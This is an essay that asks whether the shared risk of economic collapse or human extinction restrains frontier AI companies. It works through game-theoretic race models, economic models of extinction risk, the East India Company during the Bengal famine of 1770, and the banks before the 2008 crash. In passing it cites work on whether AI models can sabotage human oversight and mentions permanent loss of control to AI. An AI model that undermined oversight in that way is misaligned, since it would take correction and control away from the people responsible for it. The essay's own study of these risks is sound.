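# Would the collapse of civilisation also destroy AI companies, and does that restrain them?

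## The argument and what it needs to be true

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some researchers, and some of the companies' own leaders, warn that these models or their successors could cause a collapse. This can mean economic and social breakdown, in which people lose their livelihoods and institutions stop working, or it can mean human extinction or permanent loss of control to AI. Because either kind of collapse would ruin or kill the developers too, some people conclude that they will avoid causing one. This is called the mutual vulnerability argument.

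Applied to companies, the argument concerns economic and social breakdown. An AI developer needs customers with money to spend, engineers whose wages can buy something, suppliers of chips and electricity, and courts that enforce its contracts. In a breakdown it would lose its customers and its workforce at once, so a company that wants to keep making money has to want society to keep working.

The argument is about extinction when it is applied to the companies' leaders. A reader made it in a comment on *Sabotage Evaluations for Frontier Models*, a 2024 forum post by Duvenaud, Benton and colleagues about testing whether AI models can undermine human oversight. The commenter wrote that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run OpenAI and Anthropic, have families, and that in the scenarios under discussion "these guys would die the same deaths as the rest of us". Money would not save them, the commenter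 argued, so they would hardly do this work if they expected it to kill them. The commenter also compared them to a king who vaccinates all his people by a new method and takes the same dose himself.

This argument has some merit, since few people would board a plane whose engineers refused to fly in it. In *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay from 2026, a philosophy teacher describes students who grasp the case for extinction risk and then ask, "Why are we still building this?" On the mutual vulnerability argument, the answer is that the builders have examined the danger with their own lives at stake and judged it small.

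The commenter's opponent in the same thread replied that a medicine won't spread if it kills everyone within a week, but that a ruler can persuade himself to accept one that kills ten years later if it comes with a good enough deal.

### Whose loss

"The company" in this argument stands for several parties who would lose different things. The company itself is a legal entity, which can go bankrupt but has no life to lose. Because of limited liability, its shareholders can lose only the money they invested, and they can sell their shares before a collapse.

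Managers have their lives, reputations and power at stake, but sometimes hold little equity in the company. *Sam Altman says he doesn't need equity in $27 billion OpenAI* (Robison, 2023) reported that Altman felt he already had "enough money" and that other "selfish" benefits drove him. The prospect of a lower or higher share price influences a manager in that position less than it influences an investor.

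The staff stand to lose their wages, any shares they hold, and their lives. The forum commenter emphasised that OpenAI and Anthropic together have almost 2,000 staff, who surely care about their families. But being exposed to a catastrophe doesn't give them a say over it. If an engineer resigns over the danger, the project loses one worker and continues.

### A rule with five conditions

Suppose a decision-maker gains G by going ahead with a dangerous project, and would lose V in a collapse. Holding back would lower the probability of that collapse by D. Going ahead therefore carries an expected cost of D times V, and a decision-maker who weighs only his own gains and losses holds back when

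G < D × V

The overall level of danger does not appear in the rule. D is zero for anyone who thinks a collapse is equally likely whatever he does, so he has no more reason to stop if he puts the chance at 50 per cent than if he puts it at 1 per cent.

Five conditions settle how large D × V is. Dependence, share of the loss and patience set V. Belief and influence set D.

Dependence is how much a company, or the people who run it, would lose if society broke down. This is the condition of the mutual vulnerability argument that most clearly holds today, because a frontier developer would have very little left without customers, staff or power stations. Dependence could weaken if a company came to need fewer people.

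The share of the loss is the part of the total damage that falls on whoever makes the decision. The rest is an externality, meaning damage that falls on others and so does not enter the decision. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), private companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many of AI's harms fall on third parties. When someone uses an AI system to make sexual images of a person without consent, the victim suffers psychological and social harm that the cost of the product does not include. More competition does not fix this, as *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues in the case of misinformation. Nearly every generative system carries that risk, so as long as demand for the tools is strong, even a perfectly competitive market does not account for the harm.

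Governments can make AI companies bear more of the costs that now fall on others. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, treats voluntary action by developers as insufficient and lists regulation, liability and mandatory insurance among the instruments that could shift these costs. Liability, however, works only if courts still function after the disaster.

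If humanity went extinct, an AI leader would lose his life, which is all he has, but his share of the total loss would be one life in eight billion. Growiec and Prettner (2025) show in *The Paradox of Doom* that a purely selfish person has no reason to distinguish between his own death and the end of humanity, since both cut his life short. Self-interest alone therefore gives the leader the same motive to avoid ending the world as to avoid a fatal car crash, and people accept small risks of fatal car crashes every day for ordinary gains. A leader who also cares about his children, or about strangers, has more to lose, so his V is larger. But then altruism supplies part of the motive that the argument attributed to self-interest.

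Patience is the weight a decision-maker gives to later losses relative to present gains. Growiec and Prettner cite a meta-analysis of experiments in which people discount the future by about 33 per cent a year on average, while macroeconomic models typically use about 5 per cent. A loss ten years away counts for about 61 per cent of its size at the lower rate and about 6 per cent at the higher rate.

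Their main finding is stranger: acknowledging a risk of extinction makes people less patient, because it may abolish the future for which they would be saving. Parents can hedge against their own deaths by having children, and nothing hedges against everyone's. The greater the danger, they conclude, the weaker the incentive to invest in reducing it. Some rough arithmetic shows how that can be. If the risk of extinction is 2 per cent a year, humanity can expect to last about 50 years, and taking one point off the risk adds another 50. If the risk is 10 per cent a year, humanity can expect ten years, and taking one point off adds about one. (The paradox concerns partial cuts. Someone able to remove the danger altogether would not face it.)

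Belief is whether the people who decide think the collapse is a real possibility. The D in the rule is their own estimate, so a developer who sees no danger has a D of zero however much he stands to lose. Self-interest may distort that estimate. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) lists, among the pressures behind dangerous AI development, the human tendency to see oneself as good and to think in line with one's interests. Extinction is also easy to dismiss because it has no precedent. The sceptic in the forum thread went further, arguing that higher stakes usually increase the pressure to rationalise. If so, the king's willingness to take his own vaccine shows his subjects that he believes in it, but is only weak evidence that it is safe. Belief also doesn't guarantee restraint, since some AI leaders say they could die too but continue to build AI.

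Influence is how much one company's restraint lowers the probability of collapse, given what its rivals do. Competition affects both sides of the rule. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious one. This raises G. If the less cautious company then releases something just as dangerous, D also shrinks.

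### An invented example

Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and would lose all of it in a collapse. It expects to gain $100 billion from going ahead with a new model. Holding back would cut the risk of collapse by 5 percentage points, which is worth $50 billion to the company (5 per cent of $1 trillion). The expected gain is larger, so the company proceeds.

Suppose the company's rivals would go ahead anyway, so that its own restraint cuts the risk by only 1 percentage point. It then weighs a $100 billion gain against an expected loss of $10 billion, and proceeds with less hesitation. But if the collapse would cost everyone together $100 trillion, that 1 point of risk is an expected loss of $1 trillion, ten times the company's gain.

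| Who bears the loss | Loss in a collapse (V) | Cut in risk (D) | D × V |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | $1 trillion | 5 points | $50 billion |
| The company, if rivals go ahead anyway | $1 trillion | 1 point | $10 billion |
| Everyone | $100 trillion | 5 points | $5 trillion |
| Everyone, if rivals go ahead anyway | $100 trillion | 1 point | $1 trillion |

Even though a collapse would wipe out the company in this example, stopping would pay only if the company believed its restraint cut the risk by more than 10 percentage points. For society as a whole, any cut above a tenth of a percentage point would outweigh the company's $100 billion. The company's threshold is a hundred times higher only because it bears 1 per cent of the total loss.

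The gap widens if the company gives less weight to the future. If the collapse were ten years away and the company discounted at 5 per cent a year, the $50 billion would be worth about $31 billion today.

### How rivals change the answer

The fall from 5 points to 1 was an assumption, and economists disagree about how large such a fall can be. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two players, representing states, racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work humans do. The winner takes the prize, but if the system turns out to be unsafe, both players suffer the same catastrophe.

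In an invented example, two players compete for a prize of $1 trillion. Deployment costs $100 billion, the system has a 90 per cent chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would lose each player $10 trillion. Going first has an expected value of minus $200 billion: $900 billion from the prize, less $1 trillion for the catastrophe and $100 billion for deployment. Coming second has an expected value of minus $1 trillion, because the runner-up gets no prize and runs the same risk. Going first is $800 billion better, so both players race even though each expects a loss. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, going first would still be $800 billion better, because the expected loss from the catastrophe is the same whether a player comes first or second.

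Tan calls the range in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and it widens as the catastrophe grows. Nuclear deterrence works differently, on this account, because a state that refrains from striking first can expect to survive. The advantage of going first increases if each player thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. Suppose a player rates its own system 90 per cent safe and the rival's 85 per cent. Coming second now costs an expected $1.5 trillion, and the advantage of going first rises to $1.3 trillion. D in the rule is now negative, meaning that the player thinks its own restraint would make a catastrophe more likely, so fear of the catastrophe gives it a reason to hurry.

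The algebra is sound, but much of the argument depends on the premise that waiting leaves the danger unchanged. If that premise is false, shared danger can restrain people. According to Tan's summary, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) finds that mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Its players have yet to decide whether to race, whereas Tan models a race already under way. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts with models of competition and mutual sabotage, and finds that adding cumulative existential risks could create conditions for cooperation. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), also about states, calls the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma, in which cooperation serves both sides if each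 can trust the other to cooperate.

Game theorists call this structure a stag hunt. Two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but each will settle for a rabbit if he expects the other to leave. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* applies this to mutual destruction: each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and to go ahead if the other goes ahead. So D can change for the same company, depending on whether rivals would follow its restraint or exploit it, and on what the company expects them to do, which no model can determine in advance.

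### Counting the benefits

The example ignores that nobody can measure a 5-point cut in the risk of collapse, and that a company has choices between going ahead and stopping, such as longer testing. Its largest omission is AI's benefit to anyone other than the company. The table compares society's $5 trillion with the company's $100 billion, but customers, patients and workers might gain far more than the company does. If the company captured only a fiftieth of the total gain, that total would also be $5 trillion, and society would have no reason to prefer stopping.

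Growiec and Prettner (2026) weigh the benefits of AI against the risk of extinction in *The Economics of p(doom)*, first circulated in March 2025. They imagine a benevolent planner who decides on behalf of everyone whether to build transformative AI, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. The economy grows by 1.75 per cent a year without an AI takeover of economic decisions and, in their baseline, by 30 per cent with one, which also brings some risk of extinction. Assuming what they regard as realistic risk aversion and a discount rate of 3 per cent, they find that the planner should build only if the probability of immediate extinction is below 0.28 per cent.

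The threshold is so low because the paper's baseline assumes a limit to how much welfare extra consumption can add. People who are already comfortably off are close to that limit, so enormous growth adds little to their welfare, while extinction takes away nearly everything. If each doubling of consumption instead always added the same amount of welfare, the planner would accept a risk of about 45 per cent. The paper describes its results as extremely sensitive to risk aversion.

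That sensitivity matters for the mutual vulnerability argument because, as Growiec and Prettner observe, the choice may fall to a few leaders of AI companies, whose past business success suggests that they mind risk less than most people do. Such a leader could take the gamble even though he would suffer the catastrophe with everyone else. Being patient would not necessarily stop him. In the version without a ceiling, a more patient planner accepts a higher risk of immediate extinction, because the rewards of growth also lie in the future.

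The findings on spending point the same way under both assumptions. Even without the ceiling, the planner would give up 87.5 per cent of all consumption, every year for ever, to remove a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction. To remove a 1 per cent chance of immediate extinction and a further 1 per cent chance 50 years later, the planner would still give up at least 10 per cent of consumption a year. These figures assume that the risk is removed completely, which no one can offer, so they show what safety would be worth but not how much of it a given budget could buy. The model also takes growth and discount rates as given, and the paper's figures for actual spending, such as $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020, are old. Still, a company worth $1 trillion that spends its own money and counts only its own losses has no reason to spend anything close to what the planner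 would.

### Eight cases

Eight cases test the conditions, mostly one or two at a time. The East India Company, a trading company that came to rule Bengal, tests patience and the difference between a company's stake and that of the men who ran it. The banks of 2008 test belief, because a banker guards only against a crash he thinks possible. Nuclear plant operators after the accident at Three Mile Island test influence in an industry where one operator's failure can damage all the others. Companies that automate their own customers' jobs test the share of the loss, since each firm keeps its whole saving on wages but bears only part of the fall in demand. Oil states test dependence, by showing how rulers behave when their income does not come from their people. The AI leaders who say they could die too, and build anyway, test whether belief restrains people who doubt their own influence. Anthropic's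 share sale of 2026 also tests the share of the loss, this time for investors with limited liability. The AI industry's pauses of 2026 test influence among the frontier developers.

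## The East India Company and the Bengal famine

The English East India Company belonged to shareholders in London and took control of Bengal in the 1760s. It depended on the taxes its subjects paid and the cloth they wove. When drought struck in 1769, the Company kept collecting taxes, and at least a million people probably died in the famine that followed. Collapse here means economic and social breakdown in a single region.

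### Why a ruler who stays takes less

There is a good theory of why the Company should have behaved better. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) starts from a puzzle about China in the 1920s, when warlords controlled much of the country. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, used his army to put down roaming bandits, and most people in his territory apparently much preferred him to the bandits. The puzzle is why they would prefer a thief who stayed, since warlords taxed heavily and kept much of the money.

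A "stationary bandit" has a reason to leave his victims something, because people who expect to lose everything stop producing, and then there is nothing to steal. If they know that he will take a fixed share and keep other thieves away, they plant, save and invest, and the amount he takes grows with the total.

Suppose a province produces goods worth 100 a year, but will produce nothing more if someone takes everything. A bandit takes the 100 and leaves. A ruler who stays and takes a third each year gets 33 in the first year, but 133 by the end of the fourth. His choice depends on how long he expects to stay in power. If he sees a one in three chance each year that a rival will drive him out, he can expect to collect taxes for three years on average. That comes to about 100, the same as taking everything at once. If the risk is higher, he gets more by taking everything now.

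Olson describes the extreme case of a ruler who cares only about getting through the next year. He gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it would yield that year, by repudiating his debts and by printing money. Because he has no interest in future output, he has become a roving bandit again.

McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, call the lasting ruler's stake in his territory "encompassing". This stake limits what he takes and makes him pay for public goods such as order. But a ruler who collects a third of all income gets only a third of the benefit of a flood bank, so he will build one only if it adds at least three times its cost to the province's income. If it costs 10 and saves crops worth 25, his share is about 8, so he doesn't build it. Even a patient ruler therefore neglects much that his subjects would have paid for.

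The economist Tyler Cowen has never found Olson's stationary bandit theory fully convincing. In *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006), he objected that it treats the ruler as something like a profit-maximiser, which Stalin and Mao were not. The East India Company is a fairer test because its purpose was profit. On paper, it also had unusually good reason to plan ahead. Olson thinks subjects once valued dynasties partly because a king who expects his son to succeed him plans further ahead. As a permanent joint-stock corporation from 1657, the Company needed no heir, and it lasted until 1874.

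### Taxes and grain in the famine

The Company's army defeated the Nawab, Bengal's ruler, in 1757, and in 1764 it beat an alliance of one of his successors, the neighbouring state of Awadh and the Mughal emperor. The next year the emperor gave the Company the *diwani*, the right to collect Bengal's taxes. The Nawab formally kept responsibility for defence and justice, but Marshall's *Bengal* (1988) describes his independence as a fiction that the Company preserved for its own convenience. Within a few years the Company had raised land revenue by about 30 per cent. It could now buy Bengali cloth with this revenue instead of shipping silver from England.

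The rains were poor in 1768 and stopped early in 1769, which scorched the main rice crop. By the end of 1769 rice cost twice as much as a year earlier, and in 1770 the average price was six times that of 1768. Smallpox spread at the same time. The failed harvest started the famine, and the Company's conduct is relevant to how many people died of it.

In January 1770 John Cartier, the Company's governor in Calcutta, proposed cutting the land tax by about 7 per cent in the worst districts. Ten days later he changed his mind, because people were still paying. His Council recommended leniency towards cultivators who could not pay, but after a poor spring harvest it raised the tax by 10 per cent to meet its revenue target. Muhammad Reza Khan, the Nawab's deputy, had advised the increase. In December he had also asked the Council to set its demands in proportion to what each peasant grew, but he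 received no reply.

The Company did provide some relief. It paid 46 per cent of the cost of distributing rice in Murshidabad, the Nawab's capital, where each person was to get about a pound a day. The Nawab, Reza Khan and two other rich men paid the rest. Similar schemes in Calcutta and Burdwan fed about 3,000 people a day, in a famine that affected some 30 million. The Company had bought 120,000 maunds of rice (more than 4,000 tonnes) for its army in October 1769. It told local officials to prevent anyone from monopolising the grain trade, but many of its own employees and their Indian agents bought up grain and created monopolies.

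This was partly because the Company lacked the capacity to give relief. The usual remedy in a bad year was a tax holiday for landlords, who were supposed to pass it on to the peasants. The economic historian Tirthankar Roy points out that the Company did not know the lesser landlords or command their loyalty, and distrusted the Nawab's officers, who had the local knowledge. Even if the Company had wanted to spare its taxpayers, it might have struggled to do so. However, it did not need local knowledge to raise the tax.

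### How many died

The usual estimate is that ten million people died, a third of the population. It comes from the Company's own officials, and Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, repeated the proportion. In June 1770, Richard Becher, the Company's representative at Murshidabad, put the loss higher, at three people in every eight.

Nobody had counted the population beforehand, and many of these officials seldom left Calcutta. The few local reports of deaths covered small, atypical areas. Cultivators moved readily in a famine, so the people missing from an empty village might have died or gone to find food, and some of those who left came back. Births also fall in famines, so famine deaths don't account for all of the decline in population.

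Rajat Datta, a historian of Bengal's rural economy, estimates that the famine killed about 1.2 million people, or 4 to 5 per cent of the population. The demographer Tim Dyson calls ten million deaths "barely credible", because the annual death rate would have had to rise by at least 500 per cent, but he gives no figure of his own. *The Corporation That Changed the World* (Robins, 2012) gives a range of one to ten million, and the evidence doesn't support a much narrower one. Northern Bengal and Bihar lost the most people, while parts of the south-east escaped the famine and had a surplus of rice.

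Who died also matters for a test of self-interest, because the dead included many of the people who made the goods that the Company shipped to London. In the districts of Malda and Purnea, between a third and a half of the dead were spinners and weavers. By one estimate, a third of the people who raised silkworms around Murshidabad died. When the next season's planting began, much of the land had nobody to till it.

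The Company's tax revenue nevertheless held up. Hastings reported to the directors in 1772 that net collections in 1771 had exceeded even those of 1768, the year before the famine, because the revenue had been "violently kept up to its former standard". One method was a levy called *najay*, which made the surviving inhabitants of a district pay the taxes of neighbours who had died or fled.

### Who expected to stay

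On Olson's theory, a permanent corporation that took a large share of Bengal's output should have been a stationary bandit. But the men who made its decisions had much shorter time horizons than the corporation, and they could profit at its expense.

Most employees went to Bengal to make a fortune and bring it home. They traded on their own account, and rulers gave them presents. During the famine, an employee who bought rice at the end of 1769 and sold it at the average price of 1770 would have tripled his money. The damage to Bengal's future tax revenue would have fallen on the Company, after he had left. His own restraint would hardly have changed the course of the famine. He therefore failed three of the five conditions for the mutual vulnerability argument: patience, share of the loss and influence.

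Adam Smith (1776) wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* that once a Company employee had carried his fortune out of the country, it was all the same to him "though the whole country was swallowed up by an earthquake". He thought the shareholders were not much better, writing that no other rulers had ever been "so perfectly indifferent about the happiness or misery of their subjects".

Some shareholders wanted higher dividends. By 1767 they had raised the dividend from about 6 to 10 per cent and were pressing for 12.5, but Parliament temporarily stopped further increases. Others cared more about the votes that came with the stock, which gave them some say over who got the lucrative posts in India. Smith thought that a man who could use this influence for a few years to place his friends often cared little about the dividend or even the value of his shares. Shareholders who did care about the value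 could sell, ideally in 1769, when the price peaked.

The Company was also both ruler and merchant in Bengal. Smith argued that as ruler it should have wanted Indian goods to sell at the highest possible price and European goods to reach India cheaply, because that would make its taxpayers rich. As a merchant, it wanted to pay little for Indian goods and charge a lot for European ones. Its interest as a merchant therefore conflicted with the interest in Bengal's prosperity that Olson's theory depends on.

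Smith was not neutral about the Company. Donoghue notes in *Adam Smith on the “Wretched Spirit of Monopoly” in the East Indies* that Smith had set out to make "a very violent attack" on Britain's commercial system, and that the Company, with its legal monopoly of Asian trade, was the complete example of what he opposed. His account of the Company's employees still fits what happened when the directors ordered them to stop monopolising grain, because the employees could make far more money by ignoring the order.

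### The rescue of 1772 and 1773

The employees' fortunes also helped to bring on the Company's financial crisis. A man in Calcutta who wanted to send money to England could pay rupees into the Company's treasury in the city and receive a bill of exchange, which the Company had to cash in London. This gave the Calcutta Council money to spend and left the directors with the debt. *The East India Company crisis of 1772* (Bowen, 2009) records that the value of the bills the Company had to honour rose from £296,562 in 1770/1 to £1,577,959 in 1771/2. The bills exceeded limits the directors had set, but the directors' committees advised paying them because refusing might have ruined the Company's credit.

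The Company owed the British government £400,000 a year, according to *The Regulating Act for India, 1773*, and had lost tea sales in America, where about 85 per cent of the tea was smuggled Dutch tea. In the autumn of 1772 it tried to sell tea in London but found few buyers. On 29 October, according to American Heritage's *1772 Two Hundred and Twenty-five Years Ago*, the bank refused to renew the Company's loan. The Company had no money to repay it, although eighteen million pounds of tea lay in British warehouses.

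The Company appealed to the government, which lent it £1.4 million, according to *The Tea Act*, a short history of the measure. The Tea Act of 1773 let the Company ship tea to America on its own account, cutting out the merchants in between, but kept the tax that the colonists resented. That December, protesters in Boston threw a cargo of the Company's tea into the harbour.

In return for the rescue, Parliament limited the Company's dividend to 6 per cent until it repaid the loan, and the Regulating Act of 1773 gave the government more control over how the Company ran its territories. UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company* recounts that parliamentary committees had already severely criticised the Company's administration. The Prime Minister, Lord North, told the Commons that the Crown would govern the territories better than the directors did.

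Robins compares the loan to the rescues of Lloyds and the Royal Bank of Scotland more than two centuries later (see the next section). The outcomes are comparable, since both times the state judged a private company too important to lose. But there is little sign that anyone setting the tax demand in Calcutta in 1770 was relying on a loan from London. Expecting a rescue would have given the Company less reason to be cautious. Since this rescue was apparently not expected, it mainly shows that a company can do enormous damage to the society it depends on and still survive.

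### Did the famine hurt the Company?

There is a serious case against blaming the Company's financial crisis on the ruin of Bengal. Bowen notes that the Calcutta Council set up an emergency fund as early as October 1769, because tax revenues were falling short of its expectations while civil and military spending rose at an alarming rate. The worst of the dying came months later. The Company had also just fought an expensive war against Mysore, in southern India. Then in June 1772 a London bank failed and credit dried up across Britain and beyond, which left the Company badly exposed because it relied on short-term loans.

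The timing fits this account better. The Company's costs were out of control before the famine, and its cash ran out in a general credit crisis. The famine killed weavers and emptied farmland, which probably made things worse, but British officials already thought Bengal's economy was deteriorating before it began. If Hastings was right about the revenue, the famine cannot have greatly reduced the Company's tax income in the first two years.

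The revised account raises a problem for the mutual vulnerability argument that is absent from the simpler story, in which the Company depended on its subjects and failed to act on that dependence. On this account, the Company avoided much of the loss from the famine because it could make the survivors pay the taxes of the dead. It plainly needed a population in Bengal, but for a few years at least it could manage with a smaller and poorer one. V in the rule, the decision-maker's own loss, was therefore far smaller than the loss to Bengal, even for a corporation that was supposed to take the long view.

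### When even a patient owner destroys

Olson's theory suggests that if the Company had belonged to one immortal owner who answered to nobody, he would have preserved Bengal, up to a point. But the mathematician Colin Clark showed in 1973 that such an owner can still profit by destroying what he owns. Clark was writing about animals such as whales, which people can harvest for ever if they take no more than the annual growth.

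If a stock of whales is worth 100 and yields 5 a year, but money earns 10 per cent elsewhere, the owner can kill all the whales, invest the 100 and collect 10 a year for ever. He has this incentive even if he is patient and has no rivals, because he treats the whales as one investment among several and they yield less than the alternative.

A real owner could catch some of the animals and leave the rest, which often multiply faster once the population is thinned. He would keep catching them as long as leaving one more in the sea added less value through future growth than its sale price would earn in the bank. In the simplest textbook model, where catching costs nothing and a small population grows by at most 5 per cent a year, an owner who can earn 2 per cent elsewhere keeps the stock at 30 per cent of its natural maximum. At 4 per cent he keeps it at 10 per cent, and at 5 per cent or more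 he catches every animal. Extinction also requires that the last few animals be worth more than they cost to catch. Some species survive because rare animals are expensive to find.

The result corrects Olson's theory on one point. An owner with an endless horizon may still discount the future heavily if his money could earn high returns in the meantime. Such returns probably do not explain Bengal, and the short stays of the men in charge explain far more. British government bonds paid less than 4 per cent at the time, so a single patient owner would have had good reason to let the province recover.

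Clark's arithmetic could matter more to a frontier developer if its leaders expect money put into the next model to grow many times faster than the ordinary economy. They would then give very little weight to damage to that economy ten years later. But the owner who sells his whales needs a bank that survives to pay him interest, and the men who got rich in Bengal needed to be able to retire to England. If every country broke down at once, the developer's profits would be worth little, at least if it still needed to trade with other people.

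## Banks before the crash of 2008

Unlike the East India Company's employees, who could take their fortunes home to England, the bankers whose lending led to the crash of 2008 lived in the economy they damaged. The banks' chief executives also had large sums invested in their own banks. If a personal stake in avoiding disaster makes people cautious, they should all have been careful. The collapse in this case was economic, and governments halted it partway by rescuing the banks.

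### How one bank's losses reach the others

A bank borrows for short periods and invests for long ones. Suppose 97 per cent of the money it used to buy bonds came from loans due within days or weeks, and 3 per cent came from its shareholders. While lenders keep renewing the loans, the profits are large. But if the bonds lose 3 per cent of their value, the shareholders' money is gone, and lenders who suspect this stop renewing their loans. The bank then has to sell its bonds quickly.

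When a bank in trouble sells bonds, the price of similar bonds at other banks falls. Those banks lose part of their own cushion against losses, and their lenders start to worry too. Before 2008 the big banks also shared many of the same lenders, such as money market funds, which put savers' cash into short-term debt. A bank that took more risk therefore made its rivals less safe, and it paid nothing for doing so.

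Many of the bonds were backed by subprime mortgages, home loans to people with poor credit records. Banks pooled thousands of these loans and sold investors claims on the repayments, a process called securitisation. When house prices fell and borrowers defaulted, nobody could easily tell which banks would bear the losses. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008. A money market fund that owned some of its debt could no longer repay savers in full, so savers pulled their cash out of similar funds. Those funds then had less to lend to banks that were still solvent.

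Credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults, tied the banks together even more closely. At a House hearing in October 2008, Christopher Cox, who headed the Securities and Exchange Commission, said that these contracts had multiplied the damage from bad mortgages. He said they covered a nominal $58 trillion, and that the firms trading them didn't know where the exposures were (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, *The Financial Crisis and the Role of Federal Regulators*, 2008).

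### Greenspan's mistake

The best-known witness at that hearing was Alan Greenspan, who had chaired the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, for 18 years until January 2006. He had long argued that markets regulated themselves better than governments could. Earlier in 2008 he wrote that bank loan officers knew far more about the risks of the firms they dealt with than regulators did.

Henry Waxman, the committee's chairman, asked Greenspan whether he had been wrong. "I made a mistake", Greenspan replied, as the Los Angeles Times (2008) reported. He had presumed that banks' self-interest made them the best protectors of their own shareholders. He had found a "flaw" in his view of how the world worked, which shocked him because he had seen that view succeed for 40 years.

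Alan Greenspan had applied the mutual vulnerability argument to banks, reasoning that a bank would take care because ruining itself would also ruin its owners. He only partly retreated from this view. He told a congressional committee that derivatives markets other than credit default swaps were working well, and that he still did not fully understand why the banks had failed to protect themselves.

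Greenspan blamed the failure partly on banks having too little at stake. Investors wanted mortgage securities so badly that the firms creating them thought they could sell each one before it put their own shareholders' money at risk. The firms therefore had no incentive to check the loans. Greenspan wanted to make them keep a meaningful part of whatever they issued. He also blamed the banks' risk models, which generally used data from only the previous two decades, which he described as a period of euphoria.

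A problem with his remedy is that some of the banks that lost most had kept a great deal of the risk. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash, examined the collateralised debt obligation (CDO), a security that bundles mortgage bonds and divides them into slices. Owners of the top slice are paid first. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS kept top slices because they believed their own models, in which good loans in one region would offset losses in another. Borrowers then defaulted in large numbers across the country.

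Greenspan's rule might have forced these banks to hold some of the riskier slices, and perhaps to examine the loans more carefully. But the banks already stood to lose enough to cripple them.

### Dancing while the music plays

In July 2007 Charles Prince, the chief executive of Citigroup, told the *Financial Times* in Japan that things would be complicated when the music stopped, but "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance". He added that Citigroup was still dancing. The passage became famous, and *Time* reproduced it.

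Prince's remark was about loans to private equity firms, which buy companies largely with borrowed money, although it sounds like a confession that he knew the mortgage market was about to crash. He thought the boom in these loans would end at some point, but that there was too much money available for the trouble in subprime mortgages to interrupt it.

When the Commission questioned Prince in 2010, he said that if Citigroup had stopped making such deals, it could have lost market share and key employees. He couldn't have told his bankers to sit out and "expect to have any people left", according to Naked Capitalism's *Citigroup's Chuck Prince confirms that risky behavior drives out prudent* (2010). Under the rule from the first section, Citigroup would have lost a lot by holding back (G), while rivals made most of the same loans anyway, so its restraint would have reduced the danger very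 little (D). Prince said he had asked regulators to restrain the whole industry. Naked Capitalism asked for evidence of this claim, which serves his interests as a former chief executive.

The mortgage losses had a different cause, which was that everyone around Prince regarded the top-rated securities as practically free of risk. Prince told the Commission that hearing Citigroup was putting $40 billion of them on a $2 trillion balance sheet, or 2 per cent of the total, would not "in any way have excited my attention", HousingWire reported. He left in November 2007, after $11 billion in new writedowns. By the end of the crisis, the American government owned a third of the company, according to CNNMoney.

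Prince saw a danger in buyout loans but thought he could do little about it alone, and he did not see the danger in mortgages. A larger personal stake would not have helped with the first problem, which was a failure of influence, or the second, a failure of belief.

### What the executives lost, and what they had already taken

Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, tested whether banks did better in the crash if their chief executives had more to lose. For nearly 100 American banks, they compared the chief executive's holdings of the bank's shares and options before the crisis with the bank's performance during it. The typical chief executive's holdings were worth more than eight times his annual pay. Banks whose chief executives' interests were more closely aligned with those of shareholders did no better than the others, and some evidence suggested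 that they did worse.

The chief executives did not sell their shares before the crash, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no sign that they had hedged against a fall in the share price. They lost enormous sums as a result. James Cayne, who ran Bear Stearns until January 2008, sold a stake once worth about $1 billion for $61 million that March.

Limited liability may explain why closer alignment with shareholders didn't help. Suppose the bank with 100 in bonds and 3 of its shareholders' money is offered a gamble with an equal chance of gaining 10 or losing 20. Its shareholders gain 10 or lose 3, so on average they are 3.5 better off. The lenders, or the taxpayers who rescue them, lose 17 half the time. The gamble loses 5 on average in total, but a manager who serves his shareholders accepts it.

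The five most senior executives at Bear Stearns and at Lehman finished the years 2000 to 2008 far ahead, even though their remaining shares had become nearly worthless. The standard story of the crash assumed that they had lost almost everything with their firms, but Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, added up what they took out over that period. Bear Stearns's five received about $1.4 billion from cash bonuses and sales of shares, and Lehman's about $1 billion. Both totals were well above the value of all the shares each team had owned at the start of the period, and nobody took the bonuses back.

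These two sets of findings can both be true, since an executive can take out $200 million over several years and then lose $300 million in a week. The money he has taken out doesn't make him care less about the shares he still holds, though it does mean that losing them won't make him poor. The yearly bonus affects his decisions more. Suppose he holds shares worth $100 million, and a risky line of business pays him an extra $20 million a year until it destroys the bank. If that takes six years, he collects $120 million and loses $100 million, which leaves him $20 million better off even if he knew from the start that the bank would fail.

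Bhagat and Bolton (2011) call this the managerial incentives hypothesis. They studied 14 of the largest American financial institutions over the same years and mostly sided with Bebchuk and colleagues, because pay was correlated with excessive risk-taking. But this correlation can't show what the executives knew. Any who saw the crash coming had good reason to sell everything in 2006, but the chief executives in the larger sample did not reduce their holdings. Fear of alarming the market might have stopped some of them from selling, though it would not have stopped people lower down, whose trades nobody watched.

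### The bankers' own houses

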